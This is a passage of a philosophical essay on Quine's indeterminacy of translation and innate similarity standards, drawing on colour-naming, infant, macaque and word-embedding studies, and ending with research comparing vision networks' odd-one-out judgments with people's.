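People easily see clusters in randomly scattered points, so Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, tested the survey's results against chance. They reduced each colour term to one point, roughly the average of the chips speakers used it for, on a chart where distance represents how different two colours look. They then measured the distance from each term to the nearest term in every other language and added up these distances. A small total means the languages put their terms in similar places.

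To estimate what total chance would produce, they turned each language's whole set of terms around the circle of hues by a random angle. This kept the spacing within each language but destroyed any match between languages. Scattering the points at random would have been an unfair comparison, because any useful vocabulary spreads its terms out over the colours. They repeated the rotation 1,000 times, and the real total was well below every random one.

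The terms also cluster near the English ones. On average, 153 of the survey's individual speaker averages fell on each of the 11 chips that mark the English terms, compared with 61 on each of the other chips.

This result describes languages in aggregate, and it concerns the centres of colour terms more than their edges. Most languages in the survey have a single word for green and blue, and almost none separates pink from red or orange from yellow. Speakers of the same language also differ. In *World Color Survey color naming reveals universal motifs and their within-language diversity*, Lindsey and Brown (2009) sorted the survey's 2,367 informants by how each used colour words. They found between three and six recurring patterns, with different patterns among speakers of the same language. In *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016)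 reported that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, left many colour chips unnamed and agreed little on the names of most others. The familiar categories appeared in rudimentary form only when the researchers analysed the patterns across the whole community.

Languages might put their colour terms in similar places because people are born with the categories, or because people share a similarity space. Regier, Kay and Khetarpal (2007), in *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space*, argued that languages divide up the colours people can see in a nearly optimal way, so that similar colours fall under one term and dissimilar colours under different terms. If everyone sees the same uneven space of colours, languages that divide it efficiently will tend to divide it in similar places. The shared-space explanation needs no inborn categories and is close to what Quine had in mind.

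### Before children have colour words

If color categories are inborn, babies should have them before they learn to talk. Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues (2017), in *Biological origins of color categorization*, tested infants aged four to six months, who tend to look longer at new things. They showed each infant one hue until it was familiar, then a different one. An infant who did not look longer at the new hue was presumably treating the two as the same sort of thing. Separate groups saw 13 different pairs of hues, all equally light. According to Science News' *Babies categorize colors the same way adults do*, the infants sorted the hues into red, yellow, green, blue and purple.

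A second piece of evidence comes from brain measurements. For the conference abstract *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants* (2016), Kuriki, Yang and colleagues used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the brains of infants aged five to seven months. Activity rose in regions at the sides and back of the brain when a patch alternated between green and blue, but not when it alternated between two greens that were just as far apart on the colour chart.

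These results don't quite establish that the categories are inborn. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) point out in *The origin of color categories* that all the infants tested were several months old and had already been exposed to a culture. The infants in the looking experiment also came from only one culture. *Infants look longer at colours that adults like*, which reanalyses the same data, suggests that looking times depend partly on which colours are attractive, and this makes them hard to interpret. Still, a four-month-old can hardly have learned a boundary between green and blue from the words "green" and "blue".

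The evidence from slightly older children is less clear-cut. In *The Development of Color Categories in Two Languages*, Roberson, Davidoff and colleagues followed English and Himba children for three years. The Himba are semi-nomadic cattle herders in northern Namibia, and their language has five basic colour terms. *Serandu*, for example, covers red, orange and pink, and *burou* covers green, blue and purple. The experimenter showed a child a coloured tile for five seconds, then asked the child to find the matching tile among 22.

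If children started out with the English colour categories, they should confuse two greens more often than a green and a blue that are equally far apart. At the first test, 26 Himba children and nine English children knew no colour terms by the experimenters' standard. When they made mistakes, both groups picked a tile that looked close to the right one, whichever category it belonged to. As the children grew older, the colour words of their own language increasingly influenced their mistakes.

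The English half of this comparison is weak because it rests on nine children, eight of whom could already name or point out at least one colour. The definition of "knowing" a colour word matters a great deal. *Knowing color terms enhances recognition* (2009) repeated an experiment in which English toddlers remembered colours better when the choices came from different colour categories, as expected if the categories are inborn. It found the advantage again, but when knowing a colour term was defined differently, the same data supported the view that children get the categories from words.

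### Adults with different colour words

Himba adults name colours differently from English speakers, and sometimes from each other. In *Color categories*, Roberson, Davidoff and colleagues asked 31 Himba adults to name 160 colour chips. The dictionary translates *zoozu* as "black", but only 35 per cent chose a black chip as its best example, and others chose a light blue or a medium green. A linguist who had seen the word used only of black cattle might well translate it as "black" and be wrong about much of its range.

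In one study, 22 Himba adults saw one pale colour chip at a time and tried to find it among 40 chips 30 seconds later. The study compared their results with those of English speakers and speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea that, like Himba, has five basic colour terms. In nearly every case, the pattern of people's memory errors was closer to the way their own language names colours than to the errors of people who spoke another language. Himba speakers' judgments of similarity also differed from those of both other groups.

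This directly challenges the harmony condition, at least for colours that are close together. Given three evenly spaced shades, a green, a bluish green and a blue, an English speaker may group the middle one with the green because she would call both "green". A Himba speaker, who would call all three *burou*, has no such reason to prefer either neighbour.

But language may not change the similarity standard itself. In one common test, people see a colour briefly and then have to pick it out from a pair. English speakers do better when the pair straddles the English boundary between green and blue, and Berinmo speakers do better at Berinmo boundaries. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* tests a model in which people who are unsure exactly what colour they saw rely partly on its category, which is reasonable when they have to remember a pale chip for half a minute.

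People's eyes may well space colours alike, with words adding a bias. Russian has separate words for light and dark blue, and its speakers tell two blues apart faster when the two have different names. According to *Language and Color Perception*, this advantage disappears when they do a verbal task at the same time, but not when the task is spatial. Korean speakers show an advantage at a colour boundary that exists in Korean but not in English, although Korean and English speakers can detect equally small differences between colours. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* (2026) notes that such effects also vary with attention, task and experience.

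### Monkeys without colour words

Macaques have nearly the same colour vision as people but no words, so Garside and colleagues tested four of them. A monkey saw a coloured disc, then a grey screen for less than a second, then four discs, one of which matched the first. It got a drink only for looking at the exact match. The colours came from a ring of 64 hues, and the monkeys completed 209,456 trials.

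A colour category should show up in mistakes, because it pulls choices towards its centre. The monkeys at first seemed to share two categories, one peach and one teal, while English speakers on similar tests show four or five. But a flaw in the colour chart could produce the same pattern. If neighbouring hues among the 64 look more alike around teal than elsewhere, a monkey will confuse teals more often even if it has no colour categories.

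The two explanations predict different mistakes. If there is a category, the monkey will mistake an outlying colour for a more central one more often than the reverse, whereas if the chart is merely crowded, mistakes between two neighbouring colours are equally likely in both directions. The monkeys' shared mistakes fitted the crowding explanation. When Garside and colleagues reanalysed three sets of human data, they found effects of both crowding and categories. They concluded that monkeys share no colour categories, and that people probably need something like language to form theirs.

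One monkey did seem to have a category of its own, for pea green, and the experimenters took this as evidence that their method can detect categories. The evidence is rather weak, because that monkey had a small injury to its visual cortex (though they kept the colours in the undamaged half of its visual field) and the crowded chart still explained its choices better overall than categories did. Monkeys also differ from people in more than language. However, an earlier experiment supports the same conclusion, since people showed a boundary between blue and green and baboons did not.

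The monkeys still mistook a colour mainly for its neighbours on the ring, so the researchers suggest that the *order* of colours is inborn even if the categories are not. This fits Quine's definition fairly well. A macaque and a person would probably agree that a given orange is closer to red than to blue, which is all the harmony condition requires, even though the macaque has nothing like the category "red".

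### Extending a new noun

Roberson and colleagues cite reports that toddlers need hundreds of trials to learn to use a few colour words, though they can learn a word for an object after hearing it once. This supports McCarthy's remark that colour does not dominate for young children, against Quine's view that colour is king in the innate quality space.

Children seem to give shape more weight than colour when they learn names for objects. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones described this tendency, now called the *shape bias*. An experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object, gives it an invented name, and asks which other objects have that name. One has exactly the same shape as the first, and others share its colour, texture or size. According to *Competition Between Object Topology and Surface Features*, children tend to choose the one with the same shape.

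*How children generalize novel nouns* notes that most researchers accept the shape bias but disagree about its cause. Landau and her colleagues' finding suggested that very young children already expect nouns to name certain kinds of category. On the rival account, children learn this expectation from language. Things called "ball" mostly share a shape, as do things called "cup", so a child who has learned enough such words comes to expect the same of the next one.

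Training experiments partly support the rival account. Earlier researchers had taught 17-month-olds to attend to shape, which produced the shape bias earlier than usual. In *Beyond the Shape of Things*, Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021) used similar training to teach 12 infants of the same age to attend to what objects are for. After seven weeks, these infants extended new nouns to objects with the same function, as adults do. Another 12 infants handled the same objects without hearing names or seeing what the objects did, and developed no such preference.

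So the weight a child gives to shape is not fixed at birth. The experiment doesn't show that untrained children acquire the shape bias in the same way, and the groups were small. The training also could not have worked unless the infants already found some functions more alike than others, which is Quine's point that some standard of similarity must come first. Older children can shift these weights much faster. According to *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format* (2025), preschoolers more readily extend a new word by a less obvious similarity, such as texture, when they compare two or more examples of it than when they see just one.

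### How closely translated words match

A dictionary that pairs "dog" with "chien" doesn't show that English and French speakers use the two words alike. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. The study used *word embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words so that words found in similar contexts get similar lists. The program learned these from each language's Wikipedia.

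To compare "beautiful" with French "beau", they took the words closest to "beautiful" in English and checked how close their French translations are to "beau". "Colourful" scored 0.55 in English, but "multicolore" only 0.22 in French. The *alignment* of the two words is the correlation between such scores over 100 neighbours, averaged over both directions of translation. Some averages over many pairs of languages are:

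| Meaning | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Best-aligned words for numbers, times and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| "Food" | 0.42 |
| "Dog" | 0.37 |
| "Sad" | 0.32 |
| "Water" | 0.28 |
| "Move" | 0.14 |
| "Feather", "branch" | 0.12 |

Two different collections of English text agreed at only 0.53 on average, so 0.37 for "dog" is fairly high. The low scores for "feather" and "branch" are more surprising if everyone finds the same kinds in nature. The researchers found no relation between how concrete a word is and how well it aligns. The best-aligned words belong to tightly organised systems that people invented and passed on, such as counting in tens.

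Languages matched better when their speakers had more similar cultures, even after the researchers allowed for geography and shared linguistic history. Words for food, time, animals and the body depended most on culture.

Later studies have complicated both findings. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) used Wikipedia in 35 languages and English test essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages. It found that concrete meanings do vary less across languages than abstract ones. The relations between words within a domain also varied less than the relations between domains.

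Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, found that how much languages agree depends on what their words are compared with. They placed 1,016 concepts in 53 languages on 13 dimensions that neuroscientists have linked to particular brain systems, including colour, shape, taste, number and emotion. With these dimensions, the average similarity between two languages was 0.63 on a rescaled correlation, against 0.33 when they compared each word with its 100 nearest neighbours. The smaller number of dimensions does not explain the higher similarity, because dimensions built from random words produced less agreement. Much of the remaining variation was associated with climate, even after they allowed for geography, language history and culture. These results fit Goodman's view that similarity depends on the respects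 in which things are compared.

These text comparisons don't test observation sentences directly. A fisherman and a city dweller could say yes to "Dog?" on all the same occasions and still write about dogs differently. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings leave out what people learn from dealing with things unless it gets into their writing.

### What looks innate and what looks taught

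The part of our shared similarity standards most likely to be innate is the ordering of simple sensory qualities. Macaques have been found to order colours much as people do, and people with different colour words seem to detect equally small differences. Some boundaries between colours are probably innate and others learned. Infants' sorting suggests that the boundary between green and blue has some basis in vision, although many languages do not mark it. Infants did not treat pink as a separate category, and *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* reports that adults are no more sensitive to differences at the boundary between purple and pink than elsewhere, so that boundary seems to be learned.

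People can more easily be taught how much weight to give each respect in which things are similar. Seven weeks of play can move an infant's attention from shape to function, and a preschooler may need only a second example. These weights matter more for "Gavagai" than colour does, because a rabbit is similar to other things in many respects. Quine could still be right that most people weigh these respects alike by the time they can talk. But some of that agreement would come from growing up among similar objects and nouns, and natural selection would explain only the innate part.

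## What shared standards fix in a translation and what they leave open

Suppose that two linguists work separately on the same unknown language, and both translate "Gavagai" as "Rabbit". We can claim that they agree, that something explains why they agree, and that their translation is right. Their agreement does not by itself show that the translation is right, although a translation that every linguist reaches independently looks as though it must be.

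Shared similarity standards give reason to expect that two linguists will agree, and they explain the agreement, at least for observation sentences. Both linguists are human, so they will probably group today's rabbit with tomorrow's rabbit and not with the empty lawn, and will write the same dictionary entry for "Gavagai". Their agreement alone does not show that the entry matches their informant's usage, because they would have agreed even if he used "Gavagai" for anything that moves at dusk.

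We can call the translation of an observation sentence right if the natives would say yes to "Gavagai?" whenever the linguist would say yes to "Rabbit?", and no whenever she would say no, including on occasions that nobody has tested. Quine himself avoided calling translations right, and wrote of "better and worse manuals rather than flatly right and wrong ones". But by his measure too, a translation is worse if it leads a linguist to expect a yes where the native would say no, since it will sooner or later disrupt a conversation.

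If both linguists match the natives on every occasion, they also match each other, so two correct translations of an observation sentence always agree. But two translations can agree without being correct, and what the linguists' agreement shows depends on whether they share similarity standards only with each other or also with the natives.

### Translators and natives with the same standards

When linguists and natives are all human, the linguists' innate similarity standards match the natives' as well as each other's. This match leads the linguists both to agree and to translate successfully, so their agreement is a fair sign of success. But they can treat it as a sign only because they already have reason to think that the natives sort scenes as they do.

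Shared similarity standards give a linguist reason to think that her informant groups rabbit scenes together and apart from lawn scenes, but she can't tell from them which of his two responses means yes. If he answers "Evet" to "Gavagai?" whenever a rabbit appears, "Evet" could mean yes and "Gavagai" that there is a rabbit, or "Evet" could mean no and "Gavagai" that there is no rabbit. Both translations fit the same grouping of scenes.

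George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, argues that Quine never explained what assent is. A linguist can find a speaker's word for "yes" by repeating his remarks back to him, but that doesn't explain what makes it a word for "yes". George thinks the most natural answer open to Quine is that a response is assent if a correct manual pairs it with "Yes". This is circular, because Quine defined a correct manual as one that matches stimulus meanings, and defined stimulus meanings by assent. It would also mean that whether an observation sentence has been translated correctly depends on which manual is correct for the whole language, even if the linguist translates that sentence first.

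The circle is less troubling for a working linguist than for Quine's theory. She assumes that people mostly volunteer remarks they accept, and from this she can soon work out which word means yes. But that assumption is about how people talk, and it doesn't come from shared similarity standards.

### Translators who share a standard that the natives lack

Kemp's porpoise is a good test because the linguists cannot assume it sorts things as they do. Suppose its squeaks are a language, and the linguists have found its signals for yes and no. It makes a certain squeak when a shoal of herring swims by, and two linguists independently write down "Small silvery fish". When the next shoal passes, they repeat the squeak, and the porpoise signals yes.

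But porpoises find fish by sending out clicks and listening to the echoes. A herring has a gas-filled bladder that returns a strong echo, and an Atlantic mackerel has none. Suppose the squeak goes with the strong echo. Both linguists expect a yes for passing mackerel and a no for an empty bottle dropped overboard, and the porpoise gives the opposite answer each time. Both linguists were wrong, and they agreed because they have similar eyes and habits of sorting.

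Agreement between two human linguists is poor evidence that a porpoise shares their similarity standards, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the linguists would settle on the same translation 95 times in 100 whether or not porpoises sort fish as people do. Their agreement then leaves the odds that the porpoise shares their standards unchanged. The linguists learn more by predicting its answers to new scenes. Suppose their predictions succeed 95 times in 100 if it shares their standards and 50 times in 100 if it doesn't. Each success then multiplies the odds in favour of shared standards by 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, and five successes in a row multiply them by about 25.

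This only works if the scenes are varied. If the linguists test only herring, their predictions will succeed 95 times in 100 either way, so they would learn nothing even from a thousand successes.

In a note to *Quine's Empirical Assumptions* (1969), Noam Chomsky raised a similar doubt about real experiments. Some researchers had concluded that apes are worse than humans at transferring what they learn from one sense to another, and had explained this by the fact that humans have names for things. Chomsky pointed out that experimenters usually define the concepts in such tests by combining elementary physical properties, and that these concepts may fit the ape's own way of sorting things very badly. A human subject also has his own concepts, but the mismatch may not show because he understands what the experiment is about. Several laboratories could therefore agree that apes lack an ability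 when they had shown only that apes lack the experimenters' concepts.

### Translators who differ from each other

Suppose an English linguist and a Himba linguist visit a third people and hear a word applied to a leaf. The English linguist translates it as "green" and the Himba linguist as *burou*, which also covers blue and purple. Whether or not their underlying similarity standards differ, they extend the word differently. The Himba linguist expects the native speakers to apply it to a blue cloth, and the English linguist does not.

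Their disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong, before either has asked a native about the cloth. For observation sentences, disagreement between translators can therefore be more informative than agreement, since translators who agree may all be wrong. Translators can also use a disagreement to decide what to ask next. A team of linguists who sort things differently from each other should find its mistakes about the porpoise sooner than a team whose members sort things alike.

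Quine denied that disagreement always shows a mistake once we leave observation sentences behind.

### Sentences further from observation

Quine thought that translation was reasonably determinate for observation sentences, for words like "and" and "not", and for the "Whenever this, that" generalisations he called observation categoricals. He thought it became indeterminate beyond that point because the sentences of a theory cannot be tested against observation one at a time.

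In one of his examples, somebody notices that willows lean over streams and suggests that a willow root mainly nourishes its own side of the tree. This explains the leaning only if roots also get more nourishment from wetter ground and nourishment makes branches grow. The three ideas together imply that a willow at the water's edge will lean over the water, but none implies this alone, so a linguist cannot show her informant a scene that would settle what any one of them means.

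Suppose that the natives accept three sentences which one linguist translates in this way. Her rival agrees about the branches, but he translates the sentence about roots as "A willow root nourishes mainly the opposite side of the tree", and the sentence about the ground as "Roots get more nourishment from drier ground". On his manual, the natives also expect willows to lean over the water, because the roots away from the bank draw up more nourishment and send it to the branches above the stream. The trouble starts if someone takes one sentence from each manual:

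| A root nourishes mainly | Roots get more nourishment from | So the willow leans |
|---|---|---|
| its own side | wetter ground | over the water |
| the opposite side | drier ground | over the water |
| its own side | drier ground | away from the water |
| the opposite side | wetter ground | away from the water |

This is why Quine said that a person who alternated between two such manuals from sentence to sentence would produce incoherent results.

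In this small example, the first linguist can easily find evidence against her rival's manual. The natives probably also say that trees grow taller in wetter ground, and his manual would imply that they expect the opposite. To save it, he would have to change his translation of other sentences, then of others, until he had been through the whole language. Quine's thesis is that a rival could succeed. His support for this strong claim is rather thin, since the only example he was willing to rest it on, Levy's, is artificial. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that indeterminacy is in one sense a matter of degree, and that the degree is probably not very high.

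If there are such rival manuals, the harmony of similarity standards gives no basis for choosing between them, because it is only a relation between the ways in which people group stimulations. The natives and both linguists could group every scene of willows, wet ground and tall trees in the same way, and the surviving manuals would still fit, because they differ only over sentences that no single scene prompts anyone to accept or reject. The harmony also gives no basis for choosing between systematic reinterpretations of what single words refer to, though these leave the translation of whole sentences unchanged. Kemp thinks that the harmony, as Quine formulated it, may cover only the sounds of speech and obvious things like thunder and rabbits.

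Quine also applied the thesis to people who speak the same language. If one translated English into the foreign language by one manual and back into English by a rival manual, "A willow root nourishes mainly its own side" would come back as "A willow root nourishes mainly the opposite side". Two sisters could in principle interpret each other in this perverse way and never run into trouble, although they share their ancestry and upbringing about as fully as two people can.

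In practice, Quine expected linguists to agree about theoretical sentences too. A linguist assumes that natives think as she does until something suggests otherwise, so she reads her own ontology and linguistic patterns into their speech wherever their behaviour allows. Quine thought this was reasonable, but concluded that the translator "is bound to impose about as much as he discovers". Two linguists with similar backgrounds will impose much the same things, so they would probably agree whether or not there was only one acceptable manual. Linguists from very different backgrounds would be a better test of whether there was only one, although if they disagreed, Quine would not infer that one of them was mistaken.

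### Chomsky's objection

Chomsky read *Word and Object* as a narrowly Humean theory, in which a person's knowledge of language is a network of sentences associated with each other and with stimuli. On his reading, Quine allowed the child only a few inborn constraints: truth-functional logic, some primitive forms of induction, the ability to form arbitrary associations, and, in Chomsky's words, quoted in the Dutch journal *De Nieuwe Taalgids*, "an innate quality space with a built-in distance measure". Chomsky thought more was needed. Quine had written that children learn sentences largely by abstracting and assembling parts. Chomsky replied that if this means more than building by analogy, it is empty until somebody specifies the inborn basis for the abstracting and assembling.

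Chomsky's account of language learning suggests an objection to indeterminacy. He holds that children learn their first language so quickly because they are born with an apparatus specific to language. If he is right, two manuals might fit everything the natives say and do, although only one describes a language that a human child could have acquired. The natives' inborn structure would then be a further fact about them that determines which manual is right.

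Chomsky also complained that Quine allowed physicists, but not linguists, a "tentative theory" that goes beyond their data. Quine (1968), in *Replies*, answered that this misread him. Physics and translation are alike in that all possible observations of nature are compatible with rival physical theories, and all possible observations of speech are compatible with rival translation manuals. They differ because nobody can judge physics from a higher and firmer standpoint, so a physicist affirms the best theory available.

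*The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* states the difference more exactly. The choice between two incompatible accounts that fit all possible evidence is merely *underdetermined* if some physical fact makes one true and the other false. It is *indeterminate* if even all the physical facts together would not decide between them. Peterson (2022), in *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination*, describes critics who accept Quine's thesis but think it harmless because they take it to be ordinary underdetermination in linguistics. Quine's defenders reply that no facts decide between rival translations.

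Quine mostly agreed with Chomsky about inborn structure. Kemp quotes a 1968 essay in which Quine calls the inborn spacing of stimulations "an innate structure needed in accounting for any learning", and sees no conflict between this and empiricism.

This reply shows that Quine did not think the mind starts out blank, but it doesn't show that inborn structure is irrelevant to the choice of a manual. Inborn structure consists of facts about nerves and genes, which belong on any complete list of physical facts. Quine had already used a fact of this kind when he told the linguist to avoid manuals that make the native grammar too complicated, because children had to be able to learn it. Chomsky's objection succeeds at least this far, since discoveries about what children can learn may rule out some manuals.

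The inborn structure that Chomsky proposed probably does not reduce the acceptable translation manuals to one. Most of it concerns grammar, and the two linguists with the willows could analyse the grammar of every native sentence in the same way. They disagree over whether a certain word means "own" or "opposite", and human children can learn either. Quine denied that he had ever extended indeterminacy to syntax, which only determines which strings of sounds belong to the language. To choose between these manuals, Chomsky would need something inborn that favours one set of beliefs about trees over another, and it is hard to see what that could be.

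The disagreement is deepest over facts about the brain. If a neuroscientist found the same pattern of activity in English speakers thinking about a thing's own side and in natives hearing the disputed word, many people would take this as evidence for the first manual. Quine could not, because he held that there is nothing to meaning beyond what people can learn from each other's behaviour in observable circumstances. He could add that people's nerves differ so much that there may be no common pattern. But if there were one, it would be awkward for him to admit it as a physical fact and insist that it had no bearing on translation. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction* similarly suggests that neurophysiological facts might decide what words denote, and that it is unclear how anyone can know in advance that no physical finding ever will. Chomsky also disputed that behaviour is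 safer ground than inner structure, because he thought theorists construct a speaker's set of dispositions from evidence, just as they construct a grammar.

The objection also depends on the natives having the innate structure in question. The structure Chomsky proposes might help a linguist choose between two translation manuals for a human language. If porpoises lack it, it gives her no reason to prefer one manual for their language over another, though it would still affect which one she found natural.

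### The preference for simple manuals

Linguists also agree because they prefer simple translation manuals. A linguist could translate "Gavagai" as "Rabbit" until the end of the century and as "Fox" afterwards. This would fit every conversation so far, just as "grue" fits every emerald examined so far, but no linguist would consider it. In this case, a linguist who chooses the simpler manual is predicting what the natives will say later, and they will correct the linguist if the prediction is wrong.

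When two translation manuals both fit everything the natives would ever say or do, the natives' behaviour will never show a linguist who uses either one to be wrong. Two linguists who both prefer simple manuals would still choose the same one, so their agreement would extend from observation sentences to the whole language. That choice needs a justification other than behaviour, and Quine's was again that children had to be able to learn the language. The linguist presumes that native minds are "pretty much like our own", so she can use what seems simple to her as a guide to what is simple for a native child.

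This makes simplicity evidence about the natives only if they share the linguist's sense of what is simple. That is a reasonable presumption about other human beings, but Quine's argument from natural selection does little to support it. People who failed to group leopards together were more likely to be killed by them, but it is much less clear that unusual ideas about grammar reduced anyone's chances of survival. Kemp notes that the harmony of perception does not automatically extend to grammar. The presumption has even less support for a porpoise. A porpoise calf might easily learn a system that every linguist finds untidy, and the manual they all preferred would then reflect only their own taste.

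Simplicity also comes in more than one kind. A linguist can often keep the natives' grammar simple by attributing strange beliefs to them, or keep their beliefs sensible by giving them a strange grammar. Quine thought nobody could reduce this trade-off to a rule, because the two have no common measure. Two linguists who both value simplicity could therefore write different translation manuals. If they write the same one, part of the reason is that they make this trade-off alike, perhaps because they had the same teachers.

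*The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction* points out that elegance, simplicity and usefulness guide our choices both when some fact decides the matter and when none does. So even if one translation manual seems much simpler to a linguist, she can't tell from that whether any fact decides between it and its rivals. She could learn more by observing which constructions native children pick up early and which mistakes they make before they have learned the rest.

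## Do machines judge similarity as people do?

The linguists could learn how a porpoise sorts fish only by showing it fish and recording its answers. The makers of an artificial network can read every number inside it, but those numbers do not correspond to particular human nerves, so reading them does not show whether the network sorts things as people do. Many researchers have therefore given people and networks the same pictures and compared their judgments.

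### The odd-one-out test

In the *odd-one-out task*, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The remaining two are the pair the person finds most alike. People's choices can be compared directly, unlike numerical ratings of similarity, where one person's 7 out of 10 may be another person's 5.

Much of the evidence comes from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object with concrete English names. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) reports that 5,301 online workers made 1.46 million judgments about these photographs, and the collection has grown since.

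A model that guesses will match a person's choice 33.3 per cent of the time. The best possible score is well below 100 per cent, because people disagree. Nearly everybody picks the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but opinion is divided on a knife, a table and a candelabra. If 60 people in 100 pick the knife, 25 the table and 15 the candelabra, a model that always picks the knife will match 60 of them, and no model can do better on average. The experimenters estimated this limit for THINGS at 67.2 per cent by having 25 people judge each of 1,000 triplets. A model that scores 50 per cent is therefore about halfway between guessing and the best possible result.

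A network for recognising images doesn't choose anything, so researchers work out its choice from its representations. They take the list of numbers the network produces for each picture and calculate how similar the lists are for each of the three pairs. The most similar pair stays together, and the remaining picture counts as the network's odd one out. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*:

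cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in the two lists, and |x|, the length of x, is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The measure is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most of the vision models tested picked the cat, relying more on surface features such as texture and background colour. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a network describes each animal with only two numbers, one for build and one for colour and texture. The fox is (1, 2), the starfish (0, 2) and the cat (2, 0). The similarity of the fox and the starfish is (1 × 0 + 2 × 2) / (√5 × 2) = 0.89.

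| Pair | Similarity | Similarity if the first number counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and starfish | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Fox and cat | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Starfish and cat | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, the fox and the starfish are the closest pair, so the network picks the cat as the odd one out. In the last column, the fox and the cat are closest, so the network picks the starfish, as most people do. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning.

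### How the test relates to Quine's condition

A person who picks the starfish as the odd one out judges the fox and the cat to be closer to each other than either is to the starfish. Quine used comparisons of this kind to define perceptual similarity. If the network also picks the starfish, its distances come in the same order. The test compares only the order, so the network's value of 0.83 needs no counterpart in a person's brain. The odd-one-out test therefore has the form of the harmony condition, with a machine in place of one of the two witnesses, and the score measures how often the condition holds.

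The match with Quine's condition is not perfect. His dog showed its standard by lifting a paw, but a network processes a picture in successive layers, each with its own representation, so the experimenter has to decide which layer to read its choice from. For networks trained on labelled photographs, Muttenthaler and colleagues used whichever of the last two layers agreed better with people, which slightly overstates the agreement.

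Quine's condition relates two individuals, but most THINGS triplets were judged by only one worker each, so a network's score measures its agreement with a crowd. The crowd was made up of online workers judging objects that have English names. A network that matched them perfectly might still judge similarity differently from the Himba, at least for colours.

### Why larger networks did not match people better

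In 2022 Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether networks that are better at recognising objects also judge their similarity more as people do. They compared several dozen networks, most of which had learned from ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They found only a weak relation between how accurately a network labelled ImageNet photographs and how often it agreed with people about the odd one out. The correlation was 0.099, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

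The weak correlation could have been a peculiarity of choosing among three pictures. To check this, the researchers made a second set of triplets, in which two pictures came from the same broad category, such as vehicles, and the third came from another. The categories, not human judgments, determined the correct answer. On these triplets the correlation rose to 0.70. So better networks were better at odd-one-out problems in general, but not at giving the answers that people gave about THINGS.

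The researchers then varied one thing at a time. A network's *architecture* is the arrangement of its computing units. Networks with different architectures but the same training agreed with people about equally often, even when some were much better at labelling photographs:

| Network | ImageNet photographs labelled correctly | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-V1 | 73.6% | 50.4% |
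| ResNet-50 | 76.9% | 51.0% |
| NASNet-L | 80.8% | 51.7% |

The number of adjustable settings in a network also made no consistent difference. The *objective*, the quantity that training is meant to improve, did matter. Two networks with the ResNet-50 architecture, trained on the same photographs with different objectives, each labelled about 78 per cent of the test photographs correctly, but one agreed with people 52.8 per cent of the time and the other 45.8 per cent.

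The training data also mattered, but this became clear only when the researchers adjusted the networks' representations. For each network, they fitted a *linear transformation*, a grid of weights that stretches and mixes the numbers in its lists. (Counting the first number three times, as in the fox example, is a very simple linear transformation.) They chose the weights to match human choices about some of the objects, then tested the network on other objects. Networks trained on photographs with captions, or on about three billion labelled photographs, then scored between 60 and 61.5 per cent, while those trained only on ImageNet mostly scored between 50 and 57.

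More data of the same kind may not close the remaining gap. The networks trained on captions scored about the same whether they had learned from 400 million photographs or 6.6 billion. A statistical model built from the human judgments alone reached about 64 per cent, so people's choices can be predicted better than these networks predicted them. The networks matched people well on animals and food, but badly on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty.

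These networks are now old, and the finding about size applies to networks trained on ImageNet. But it shows that an engineer who asks a network "Rabbit?" and gets the right answers has learned less than she may think. Training rewarded the network for telling rabbits from other things, but not for treating a rabbit as more like a fox than a cabbage.

### Texture and shape

Early image networks trained on ImageNet relied more on texture and less on shape than people do, according to experiments from 2018 and 2019 that Muttenthaler and colleagues review. Young children, by contrast, tend to extend a new noun to things of the same shape.

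This difference may not show in ordinary photographs. Nearly everything that has the texture of a rabbit also has the shape of one, so a network can label rabbits correctly by their fur alone. It would agree with people about every rabbit in the forest but disagree about a china rabbit or a rabbit-fur glove. This is like the case of the two species that recognise rabbits by different cues.

Researchers have made later networks less dependent on texture by altering the training photographs, training on images designed to mislead the networks, and using larger collections. The preference has not disappeared, however. The fox and the starfish come from a November 2025 announcement in which Lampinen and Greff report the same kind of mistake across many vision models, including ones trained without labels. One therefore cannot assume that a particular network is free of the preference for texture.

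### Near and distant kinds

THINGS mixes easy comparisons with hard ones, so a single score doesn't show where people and networks disagree. A later collection of judgments, Levels, separates three types of triplet. In *class-boundary* triplets, two pictures show the same kind of thing and the third shows another, such as two cats and a lorry. In *coarse-grained* triplets, all three show different kinds. In *fine-grained* triplets, all three show the same kind, such as three cats.

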